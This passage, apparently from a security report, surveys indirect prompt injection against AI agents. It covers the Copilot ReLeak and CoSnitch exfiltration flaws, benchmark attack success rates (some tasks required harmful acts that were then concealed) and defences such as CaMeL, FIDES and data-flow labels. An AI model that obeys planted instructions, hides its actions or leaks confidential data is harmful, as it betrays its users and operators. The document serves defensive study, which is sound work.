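| The program that opens it | A spreadsheet with a macro | Malware scan, rebuilding, a plain format | New malware, or a flaw in the checking software |
| The agent that reads it | A note with a planted instruction | Removing free text, screening, limits on the agent's actions | Unrecognised instructions to do something the agent is allowed to do |
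| The decision made from it | Flow readings that are a fifth too low | Comparison with independent readings | False readings that agree with one another |

One file can belong in several rows. OpenClaw is an open-source agent program whose users can add "skills", which are written instructions that sometimes come with programs. Pirch and colleagues note that the scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. Scanning the programs in a skill covers only part of the risk, because the model also reads the instructions and chooses its actions while running. A skill that behaved well in a test may therefore behave badly later with a different model or task.

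### What a missing return path changes

A planted instruction can pass through a data diode in the permitted direction. It needs no reply because the whole instruction arrives in one file, which the agent reads and acts on.

The missing return path can still limit the damage, depending on what the attacker wants and what other routes the agent has. An intelligence agency might run an agent inside a secret network and bring in public documents through an inward diode. An attacker could plant an instruction in one of those documents to make the agent collect secret files for an outsider. If the network has no outward route, the theft fails because the files can't leave. The agent could still delete files or mislead the analysts who rely on it, since neither requires sending anything out.

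The water plant's agent is on the business network, at the receiving end of an outward diode. The diode stops the agent from reaching back into the plant through that link. It doesn't stop the agent from sending the readings to a stranger if the business network has an internet connection. It also doesn't block a bad pump schedule, which returns by the separate route the company built for schedules. The company would have to close the agent's other exits itself.

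An attacker who gets no reply also finds it harder to improve a failed attempt. Real attackers also usually don't know the details of the system they are targeting, and repeated attempts make detection more likely, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1. Withholding replies gives only partial protection, because an attacker may learn the result in another way, such as from a public notice about low water pressure.

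### Emails and links that misled real assistants

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs, can search the emails, chats and files that its user has permission to see. On 3 December 2026, security researchers at Cato AI Labs disclosed three flaws in it, which they named ReLeak. In each case, an outsider could send an email with hidden instructions, and the recipient didn't have to open it. When the recipient later asked for something ordinary, Copilot could retrieve the email along with other material and send confidential data to the outsider.

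Microsoft fixed the ReLeak flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) describes ReLeak as a development of an earlier attack. The researchers had exposed a similar flaw a year before, and Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, quotes them as saying that "too little progress has been made" since.

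Microsoft's documentation described a block on outbound traffic from Copilot's sandbox, but AIAIAI.FYI notes that the block did not hold in the case of ReLeak. A water company that relies on such a block should therefore test from inside the agent's environment whether data can get out, and repeat the test after updates.

In August 2026 the security company Varonis described another chain of flaws, CoSnitch, through which Copilot could leak sensitive data. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaws on its own servers. The attack began with a malicious link, so it would have bypassed a staging area for files. It also tampered with the assistant's memory, which persists between conversations. Starting a fresh session clears a contractor's note from the agent's message list, but if the agent has saved something from the note to memory, the plant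 has to clear that too.

Legitimate companies can also be the sender. To counter abuse, Alibaba Cloud, a large provider of computing services, sent AI agents prompts designed to obtain local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company says it will stop, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026). A list of trusted suppliers would not protect an agent from this, because the agent's owner chose to deal with the company that sent the prompts.

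Researchers found both Copilot flaws, and neither case shows how often criminals try such attacks. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, provides some evidence that they do, reporting that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as people. This doesn't establish that any assistant obeyed the emails.

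### How often planted instructions work

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, set a pattern that many later tests follow. They built four simulated services for office work, team chat, travel booking and banking, and gave agents 97 ordinary tasks, such as counting a day's appointments. They also wrote 27 goals for an attacker, such as obtaining a security code, and placed the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly put it. Pairing every task with every attacker's goal in the same service gives:

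(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 test cases.

After each run, ordinary software checks the simulated service to see what the agent did, such as whether it sent the code. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the attacker achieved their goal. AgentDojo also measures how many ordinary tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, because an agent that refused everything would be safe from attacks but no use to anyone.

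In the original tests, the models completed fewer than 66% of tasks even without an attack. Attacks on the best agents worked in under 25% of cases, and adding a detector for planted instructions cut this to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, possibly because weaker ones also failed at the attacker's task. A low attack success rate can therefore mean that a model was unable to carry out the attack rather than able to resist it. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

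Newer tests use attacks that people have refined against current models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition that the company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. An attack succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and also conceal it. The 464 participants made about 271,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Gray Swan then turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. Anthropic's card reports Fable 5.1's results on it, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports GPT-6 Astra's.

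Two research papers describe further tests. *INFUSE* (2026) covers 40 tasks and several kinds of threat, and *LivePI* (2026) compares the channels through which planted text arrives.

| Test | Model | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 / 10 / 15 per scenario | 0.1% / 0.7% / 1.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | 15 per scenario | 8.5% |
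| Gray Swan competition | 13 models | About 271,000 in total | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model |
| *INFUSE* | Average across models | Each run counts once | 19.6% of runs |
| *LivePI*, email only | Several models | One per case | 2% to 20% of cases |

Models have improved, with GPT-6 Astra at 8.5% compared with 27.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On an older Gray Swan benchmark, attackers beat Claude Opus 4.5 within ten attempts in 33.6% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. But newer models aren't always safer. *INFUSE* found a rate of 26.3% for GPT-5 and only 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. The competition's results suggest that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability, so a company that changes its agent's model should repeat its tests.

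The channel also affects whether an attack succeeds. In *LivePI*, text planted in a group chat worked against every model, while text planted in email worked much less often. *LivePI* attributes this at least partly to how the agent software handles chat messages, which an agent's owner may be able to change without waiting for a better model.

Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. VentureBeat reports a February 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, without extra safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been nearly 100%, so some situations seem to resist the attack no matter how often it is repeated. The risk from many attempts therefore has to be measured, because it can't be calculated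 from the single-attempt rate. At the water plant, a contractor who writes one note a day would reach 200 attempts in under seven months.

The attacker's skill matters at least as much. In Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker from Gray Swan succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5. A stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions because the attacker had practised on the same scenarios. But both versions attacked the same model, so a low published success rate may reflect a weak attacker.

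Willison (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed. He thinks the way developers train their models has made these attacks much harder, but he still advises against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage. 6,000 independent failures are consistent with a success rate as high as about 1 in 2,000, and a more skilled attacker might do better than anyone who took part.

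### Ten harmful files in 10,000

A scanner's accuracy can sound better than its results. Suppose 10,000 files reach a staging area and 10 are harmful. The scanner catches 95% of harmful files and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

Harmful files caught: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, so usually 9 or 10

False alarms: 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9, or about 100.

Only about 1 in 11 of the roughly 109 flagged files is harmful, because harmful files are so rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 files were harmful, the same scanner would flag 950 of them along with 90 harmless files, so more than nine in ten flagged files would be harmful.

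The chance of catching all ten harmful files is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so at least one gets through in about two batches out of five. A more sensitive scanner might catch 99% of harmful files but wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. On average, it would stop 0.4 more harmful files per batch but raise 400 more false alarms.

A reviewer who spent five minutes on each of the 109 flagged files would need about nine hours. The bigger problem is that a reviewer who finds ten harmless files for every harmful one may start to expect them all to be harmless, like the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. If reviewers wrongly release a fifth of the harmful files the scanner caught, the number stopped falls from 9.5 to 7.6.

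The water plant can avoid this by refusing every flagged schedule without review. It would lose 1% of its good schedules, or three or four a year, and run the standard schedule on those days. A hospital waiting for test results couldn't refuse files so freely and would need the reviewers.

The calculation also assumes that the scanner keeps catching 95%, but an attacker who can keep trying will look for whatever it misses. Anthropic's screening for planted instructions cut the stronger attacker's success against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% of attempts to 12.80%. With 200 attempts at each scenario, however, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the screening. Screening is much more useful where the staging area also limits how often the same source can try.

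### When the checker reads the poisoned file

A guard has to read a file to check it, so a malicious file can harm the guard too. In 2017 Microsoft fixed a flaw in its malware scanner that could give an attacker control of a computer when the scanner read a malicious file, even if nobody opened the file.

A model that screens text has the same weakness as the agent it protects, because it also reads instructions and data together. Debenedetti and colleagues scored their tests with ordinary software because an attack that hijacks the agent might also hijack a model acting as judge, which could then record the successful attack as a failure.

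Choosing a screening model from a different company helps less than it might seem to, because a text that works on a strong agent has a fair chance of working on its screener too. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time.

A safer design gives the screening model very little power. At the water plant, the model would need no tools, network access or passwords. It would read one file, return "refuse" or "no objection", and have its memory cleared before the next file. Ordinary software would accept only those two answers and act on them. A planted instruction could then cause a wrong answer for its own file, but couldn't affect the answers for later files or make the model do anything else. The guard's file-reading program could work under similar restrictions on a separate machine.

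Many agent programs don't separate the job of controlling access to files from the job of processing incoming text. In all four that Pirch and colleagues examined, both jobs run with the same privileges, so an attacker who takes over the text processing may be able to change or skip the file controls.

Checks can also interfere with one another. Anthropic's classifiers for cyber misuse divert some of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks were among these, with none in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The diverted requests weren't a random sample, so Fable 5.1 might have failed on some of them too. But the result is a good reason to test a system with all its checks running, including any fallback that takes over when a check flags a request.

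Anthropic also combines screening of incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. In tests of Fable 5.1 using a web browser, with ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, no attack got past both safeguards. Without them, attacks succeeded in ten of the 110 scenarios. In the same test of the earlier Fable 5, one attack got past both safeguards. The attacks came from earlier tests on an older model, and nobody had adapted them to the safeguards, so a determined attacker might do better. Combining the two is still sensible because the classifier can stop a harmful action even if the screening missed the text that caused it.

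Refused files are still dangerous. If staff at the water plant ask an AI assistant to summarise the week's quarantined files, the assistant will read the text that the staging area kept away from the agent. It should work under the same restrictions as the screening model, without the ability to send, change or delete anything.

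## Can the boundary limit what a message is able to say?

A scanner can miss a planted instruction, but the 14-character pump line has no room for one. Several recent agent designs apply the same idea inside the agent. A component that has read untrusted data may pass on only structured messages, which have fixed fields with permitted types and values and no free text.

### Counting what a message can carry

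If a message has N permitted values, it carries at most log₂ N bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and log₂ N such answers are enough to pick out one value from N. A field with 16 permitted values therefore carries at most 4 bits, and a message with 20 such fields carries at most

20 × log₂ 16 = 20 × 4 = 80 bits.

A page of free text has far more room. If it holds 3,000 characters and each can be any of 64 letters, digits and symbols, the limit is

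3,000 × log₂ 64 = 3,000 × 6 = 18,000 bits.

Ordinary English uses only part of this, because readers can often guess the next letter, but a hostile sender need not write ordinary English.

The limit holds however clever the sender is, but it applies only to the contents of one message. A sender can still convey more by sending many messages or by choosing when to send them.

Each check on the pump schedule lowers the limit on how much information it can carry. The line format leaves ten digits free, which allows about 33.2 bits per line and 1,594 bits for all 48 lines. If the plant fixes the pump and start time on each line and accepts only whole speeds from 600 to 1,300 revolutions per minute, each line has 701 possible speeds and the schedule carries at most 454 bits. If the plant accepts only multiples of 50, 15 speeds remain and the limit falls to 188 bits. The pump probably works as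 well at 1,150 as at 1,147, so the plant loses very little by requiring round numbers.

A low limit on the number of bits is not enough on its own. The words "stop all pumps" are 14 characters, or 84 bits by the same count, which is close to the capacity of the 20-field message. Fixed fields protect the model that reads them because the plant's engineers chose every permitted value in advance, so an attacker can't add a sentence to the list. The number of bits is also a poor guide to harm. A single bit can close the wrong valve, so a structured message still needs a policy check.

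### One model plans and another reads

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants that can resist prompt injection* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model plans and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them.

Suppose a manager at the water company asks for a summary of the day's maintenance notes, to go by email to the duty engineer:

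1. The privileged model reads the manager's request and tells the controller to fetch the notes.
2. The controller stores the notes under a name, such as $VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller sends the notes to the quarantined model and stores its summary as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to email $VAR2 to the duty engineer, and the controller inserts the text.

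An instruction planted in the notes can corrupt the summary, but it never reaches the model that can send emails. Willison allows an exception to this separation when the quarantined model only sorts text into fixed categories, because the controller can confirm that the answer is one of them before passing it to the other model. Willison also describes a variant in which a separate sub-agent reads each file and returns only whether it is relevant, so a poisoned file can affect only the judgment of its own relevance.

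Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad", because it is complicated to build and one mistake could let untrusted text through. A later Google DeepMind paper pointed out another gap. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, so text planted in the notes could make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant would then follow the user's plan but send the document to the attacker.

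### Labels that follow the data

DeepMind's system, CaMeL, closes this gap by keeping track of where each value came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, before it could have met any untrusted data.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program. Where a step needs something from untrusted text, such as Bob's address, the quarantined model extracts it.
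3. The interpreter tags each value with its source and permitted readers, and the tags carry over to anything derived from that value.
4. Before a tool runs, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy. The email tool might accept a known address but require the user's approval for any other.

The design also helps protect privacy. The privileged model needs only the request, so the water company could use an outside provider's model for planning and a smaller one on its own computers for reading, and the provider would never receive the plant's data. However, somebody has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has two decades of experience in application security, admits that he has trouble with such policies himself.

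*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that gives data two labels. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. If operators, engineers and managers may read one file, and engineers, managers and auditors may read another, only engineers and managers may read a summary of both. If either file is untrusted, so is the summary.

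FIDES lets its planning model read trusted data directly and hides a tool's result in a named variable only when reading it would lower the trust level of the whole conversation. This avoids the problem with the 1977 policy, under which a program loses trust as soon as it reads something untrusted. The planning model can then use an isolated model to answer a question about the hidden data, with the answer restricted to a type such as yes or no.

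The label also records the answer's type. FIDES ranks types by how much information they can hold, with yes-or-no answers lowest, choices from a fixed list above them and free text at the top. A policy can therefore let an untrusted yes or no influence an important action while blocking untrusted text. At the water plant, the planner could learn that a note reports a broken pump without reading any of the notes.

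FIDES controls which data goes into a message, but an outsider who can see which tools the agent uses may still infer something about secret data from that choice. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would rule out almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

### Turning free text into fields

Some agents can't plan without knowing what the untrusted text contains. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let the reading model send the planning model whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. They built three agents this way:

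- **Shopping.** The reading model gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. That is 121 combinations, or about 7 bits per review. The planning model uses the median scores, so a single false review has limited influence.
- **Calendar.** The reading model turns an email exchange into a list of suggested times, each from a fixed set of slots.
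- **Bug fixing.** The reading model turns a bug report into a bug category, file numbers and line numbers. Another model uses these to write three repair plans. A judge that has read the report picks the best plan but returns only its number.

Requiring a field to be an integer doesn't by itself limit how much information it can carry, since an integer can be as long as the sender likes. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists so that nobody can encode text in a long run of numbers. For the same reason, a designer should give every number a range, as the shopping agent does.

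Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, apply the idea to conversations between agents that belong to different organisations. Suppose a supplier's sales agent writes to the water company's agent that only two pump bearings are left at £145, and that the company must send its full maintenance history today to reserve one. The message would pass through three stages:

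1. A model converts it into fields from a closed list, such as the part, the price and the number in stock. If the list has no fields for urgency or for maintenance records, the converted message can't include either.
2. Ordinary software checks each field and removes anything that the list doesn't permit.
3. Names that nobody can list in advance, such as the supplier's, become placeholders like "supplier_1". The software restores the real name when the company's agent replies.

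This is the "transform and verify" approach from cross-domain solutions. Here, a model transforms the message and ordinary software verifies the result. A second firewall replaces exact details in the company's own data with vaguer ones before the company's agent sees the data. In the researchers' travel example, a home address becomes "departing from the Paris area".

### Attacks stopped and work lost

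The table compares each design with a less restricted version of the same agent. The first two rows average completed work across AgentDojo's four services, and the CaMeL row uses only its banking tasks.

| Design and model | Successful attacks without the limits | With the limits | Work completed without the limits | With the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner that can't read tool results, GPT-4o | 152 | 0 | 84.3% | 46.5% |
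| FIDES with policies, GPT-4o | 152 | 0 | 84.3% | 50.0% |
| CaMeL with policies off, then on, GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Restricted types, shopping, GPT-4o | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Restricted types, calendar, GPT-4o | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Restricted types, bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |
| Agent firewall, manipulation, GPT-5 | 55.3% | 3.3% | 95.4% | 97.0% |
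| Agent firewall, personal data, GPT-5 | 88.5% | 7.8% | 96.6% | 95.6% |

Willison published no test of the two-model pattern. The first row shows a related but stricter design that Costa and colleagues measured, in which the planner hides every result and has no quarantined reader. Without any policy, this design stopped every real attack, but it nearly halved the amount of work completed.

The zero for FIDES is less impressive than it looks because Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every kind of field that any attack in the benchmark used. A water company can't know in advance which fields an attacker will choose, so it would have to label more data as untrusted and get less work done, or risk missing one. The researchers also left restricted answer types out of this test, so it provides no evidence about that part of the design. Better models reduce the loss of work. With OpenAI's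 o1, FIDES did only 6.3% worse than an ordinary agent when neither enforced policies.

The figures for CaMeL come from *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (2026), in which Garby, Gordon and Sands reran it for comparison with their own system. Turning on its policies reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half and stopped only one more attack. Most of the protection came from the two-model structure. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the user's task would never include, so a plan written before the agent read anything was enough to defeat it. The completion rates have wide margins of error because the benchmark has only 16 banking tasks, each run three times here.

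In Jacob and colleagues' results, restricting messages to fixed fields did not hurt the shopping and calendar agents, because a score or a time slot contains what they need. The bug-fixing agent lost a third of its successful repairs, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the importance of ordinary language in bug reports. No attacks succeeded against the bug-fixing agent, but that count doesn't cover false reports, which can still send it to the wrong file.

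The agent firewall let some attacks through, since a false price fits the price field as well as a true one. Across travel, insurance and property tasks, attackers still obtained personal data from Claude Sonnet 4 in 16.8% of attempts, down from 72.9%. A model judged whether each attack had succeeded, though it was given written criteria. The assistant completed slightly more work when facing manipulation, which is plausible because it had fewer distractions.

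### A machine-checked guarantee

A label is useful only if the software never loses it. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could fail to label data that revealed a secret through a step the program had skipped. CaMeL's retry loop also ran outside the label tracking, so small leaks could add up over many attempts. Tracking therefore has to cover the steps a program skips and the software that restarts it.

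The LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for writing agents. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation with the model. A program can copy a conversation, clear it or run part of a task in a separate one, which lets a developer build the two-model pattern. The researchers wrote the interpreter in Lean, which checks every step of a proof by computer, and proved their theorems about that same interpreter.

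The main theorem concerns two runs of an agent that differ only in secret data, such as the plant's network diagram. If the program always finishes, each public result has exactly the same probability in both runs, so an outsider learns nothing about the diagram from the results. If the program sometimes fails to finish, the probabilities may differ slightly. Half the total difference across all public results is at most the average chance of not finishing. With failure rates of 2% for one diagram and 4% for another, that limit is

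(0.02 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.03, or 3%.

The same theorem covers trust. Untrusted data can't influence a result labeled trusted, though here too it may affect whether the program finishes. The guarantee holds even for code that a model writes while the agent is running.

Agents sometimes need to act on untrusted data, so the language has an instruction, "endorse", that relabels a value as trusted. If a program endorses only a choice from n fixed tags, an attacker can influence the program by at most log₂ n bits, or 3 bits for eight tags. A second theorem shows that endorsing data can't expose secrets. An auditor can also search a program for every endorsement, which is harder when exceptions are scattered through ordinary code.

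The researchers built a banking agent in the language. It first tries each plan in a simulation of the outside world, so that errors caused by untrusted data don't affect later attempts. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of tasks. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and pay as it directed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't identify a false bill when the user has asked the agent to trust it. Turning endorsement off blocked this attack, but lowered the agent's completion rate with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, from 75% to 62.5%.

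The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- The developer has labelled every data source correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool.
- The model's replies follow fixed probabilities that depend only on the conversation.
- The tools and data are part of the program. The researchers list this as a limitation, because real agents use outside services.
- An observer sees the results but not how long they took.
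- For the guarantee about trust, the program doesn't endorse untrusted data. Nothing in the language stops a careless plan from endorsing too much.

### Software labels and physical separation

A proof about an interpreter also doesn't cover the computer it runs on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "trusted computing base" for everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. In the paper, this base includes the operating system, the isolation software, the policy, the component that enforces the policy and, where a system uses labels, the machinery that tracks them. The paper excludes the model from the base and advises designers to treat it as a possible attacker of the base.

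| | What it rules out | What has to be right | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data diode | Any signal back along the link | The wiring, and the absence of another route | Anything that travels in the permitted direction |
| Hardware check of a fixed format | Anything outside the format | The rules on the chip, and the absence of another route | False values in the right format |
| Labels in software | Flows of data that the policy forbids | The labels, policy, interpreter and operating system, with every action going through the check | False data with a trusted label, and leaks through timing |

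A diode's guarantee doesn't depend on software, and an engineer can confirm it by looking at the fibres. Labels fail once an attacker controls the machine that tracks them, but they are far more precise. A diode treats a file of readings as one stream, while labels can let an agent use the file's flow column in a public report but keep the engineers' comments out.

Labels also work only if every exit checks them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven real attacks on agents and finds a failure to control information flow in all of them. In one, Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data out but exempted one that looked harmless, and researchers showed that this command could leak secrets. A label on the secret would have helped only if the command had checked it.

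The water company can use both. It can use labels on the business network, where the agent handles notes, readings and contracts together, and install the diode and checking chip at the edge of the plant.

### Do the limits have to be outside the model?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* predicts that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to tell instructions from data. This prediction is part of the case for enforcing rules outside the model. Willison makes the same point about detectors, writing that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because attackers look for the remaining 1%.

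One objection is that useful work often needs free text. Abdelnabi and colleagues write that their method can't restrict the language of a general search assistant, whose job is to read whatever it finds. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) object that existing design patterns confine agents to database queries that developers have predicted. They doubt that training will ever be perfect, and propose instead to let the agent write any query and have the database block forbidden results. The database could, for example, drop any figure based on fewer than three people, a rule that would also suit the water company's customer data. Their early tests measured how fast such checks ran, not whether agents did better work.

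The rules are also hard to write. A phone app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent receives a new task in ordinary language each time, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats reliably translating such tasks into formal rules as an open research problem. Until somebody solves it, a policy will sometimes block what the user wanted or allow what the user didn't. Better training can reduce the harm when a policy allows too much, and the fall in successful attacks between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra suggests that training has made progress.

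To plan the pump schedule, the agent needs to learn from contractors' notes which pumps it can use. A quarantined reader could give each pump one of four states (available, restricted, out of service or unclear) and one of 15 maximum speeds. That is 60 combinations, or about 6 bits per pump. No sentence from a note reaches the planning model. A false note could still take a good pump out of the schedule, and a remark that fits no field, such as one about a rattle that starts when the reservoir is low, could get lost. The reader should mark such a pump "unclear" so that the operator reads the note. A better-trained reader would make fewer mistakes, but the protection against planted instructions doesn't depend on the reader's training.

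Now suppose the manager wants a summary of a 40-page electricity contract. Fields for the price, end date and notice period would cover the usual terms. But the most important clause might let the supplier cut power to the pumps during a shortage, and nobody may have thought to create a field for that. So the summary has to be free text, and a limit of 18,000 bits per page offers no useful protection.

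If a quarantined model writes the summary and the controller shows it only to the manager, these outside limits stop any sentence in the contract from making the agent send an email or a payment. But a planted sentence could still make the summary omit the clause about power cuts. Costa and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in FIDES, where an instruction in an email could produce an empty summary. Preventing that depends on the model's training, on screening, or on a person who reads the contract. Software could check that every quotation in the summary appears in the contract, which would catch invented quotations but not omitted clauses.

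If the manager then asks the agent to pay the deposit, fixed fields become useful again because they can hold the amount and account number, and software can check the account against the company's list of suppliers. The advocates of outside limits are therefore right about actions, even in a task full of free text, but the accuracy of what a person reads still depends partly on the model.

Bug fixing is harder than either task because the free text in a bug report determines what the agent should do. With GPT-5.2, a software company could keep planted instructions away from the model that writes the code, but it would get repairs for 45% of bugs instead of 68%. To get the other repairs, the company has to let that model read the reports and rely on training, isolated testing and review to guard against planted instructions.

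## What can still leave in an agent's outputs?

Fixed fields and isolated readers protect an agent from incoming data, but once an agent has read secrets, its finished work can reveal them. For example, the manufacturer of Pump 7 might ask the water company why the pump keeps wearing out its bearings. The answer depends on control logic and maintenance records that must stay inside the plant, so the company runs a second agent on an isolated machine there. This agent reads the records and writes a two-page report. An operator approves it, the outward diode carries it to the business network, and someone emails it to the manufacturer.

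A secret could leave through the report in three ways, and the outward diode stops none of them. The secret could appear openly in the text, or be hidden there in a form the operator wouldn't notice. It could also be conveyed by something other than the text, such as when a report is sent or whether one is sent at all.

### Secrets in plain view

Plain disclosure can happen without an attacker. An agent told to be thorough may paste in a page of control logic because it explains the wear, or copy a log entry that happens to contain a password. A guard can search for passwords, controller names and other known strings, but it will miss a secret in ordinary words, such as "The pump restarts ten seconds after a fault", which describes control logic without using any of those strings.

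An agent's model might not withhold sensitive data on its own. *New privacy tool helps detect when AI agents become double agents*, from the Rochester Institute of Technology, describes a study in which agents running on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models did not refuse to handle Social Security numbers through outside tools, while agents running on GPT-4o consistently refused. GPT-4o is an old model, so this comparison is a poor guide to current models, but a company's data protection shouldn't depend on which model it uses.

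*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that tracks private data with labels, as CaMeL and FIDES do, instead of searching for it. GAAP stores a permission decision for each pair of private item and recipient, such as a passport number and an airline, and prompts the user when a pair has no stored decision. It also records earlier disclosures, so if the airline sends back a booking confirmation and the agent tries to forward it to a friend, GAAP treats the confirmation as possibly containing the passport number. In the researchers' tests, GAAP blocked every disclosure attack and lowered the agent's success rate by at most 10%. It protects only secrecy, so a planted instruction can still make the agent misuse data it is allowed to share.

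Labels work best when the agent can use an item without reading it. For example, GAAP can fill in a date of birth on a form while the model sees only the name of the field. But the agent at the plant has to read the control logic to explain the worn bearings, so everything it writes afterwards carries the "control logic" label. The company must then either refuse every report or rely on human review, despite its weaknesses.

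### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives data to a service program that somebody else wrote and wants to be sure it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson pointed out that a program that does its job badly produces wrong outputs that the customer can notice, while a leak usually leaves no sign. At the plant, a bad pump speed shows up in the reservoir's level, but the company may never learn that a competitor has its control logic.

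Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups:

- **Storage.** The program writes to a file or other memory that an outsider can read, then or later.
- **Legitimate channels.** The program hides information in an output that the outsider is supposed to receive. Lampson's example is the bill for the service.
- **Covert channels.** These are paths "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is.

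In Lampson's terms, a secret hidden in the wording of the manufacturer's report travels through a legitimate channel, while a secret revealed by the report's timing travels through a covert channel. Later researchers widened "covert channel" to include misused storage.

Hidden information is hard to find because there are countless good ways to write two pages about a bearing. The choice among them could carry a message to a reader who knows what to look for, while the operator sees only a clear report. Rebuilding the file doesn't remove the message if every word stays the same. Fixed fields limit how much can be hidden because they leave the program fewer choices. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of a bill could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but thought that removing it entirely would take far more drastic measures.

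The simplest defence is total isolation, in which the program calls no other program, but Lampson considered this impractical. A more workable rule requires anything the program calls to be either trusted or confined in the same way. The program must also keep no memory from one job to the next. An agent that saves notes between tasks breaks that condition, because a secret from Monday's task could appear in Friday's report.

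For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed "masking", in which the customer decides what goes into each channel and the system enforces the decision. The water company could send a report at 6 p.m. on the first of every month, pad it to a standard length, and send a standard "no findings" page if the agent produces nothing. Then neither the report's timing or length nor whether one arrives would reveal anything about the records. Stanley and colleagues address a related leak, in which an outsider could learn something if the agent visibly changes what it does after GAAP refuses a request. GAAP therefore labels the refusal itself as private, but an outsider who can see the user's prompts still learns their timing and order.

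Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and he expected enforcement to take substantial resources. Limiting how fast information can leave takes fewer resources, but the customer must accept some leakage.

### Which secrets a rate limit protects

A rate limit caps how much data can leave in a given time. It applies whether secrets are sent openly or hidden in other data, because the device that enforces it doesn't need to interpret the data. It doesn't cover information encoded in the timing of outputs, which needs a separate limit.

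Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they can fill a terabyte or more. At 1 megabit a second, a terabyte takes

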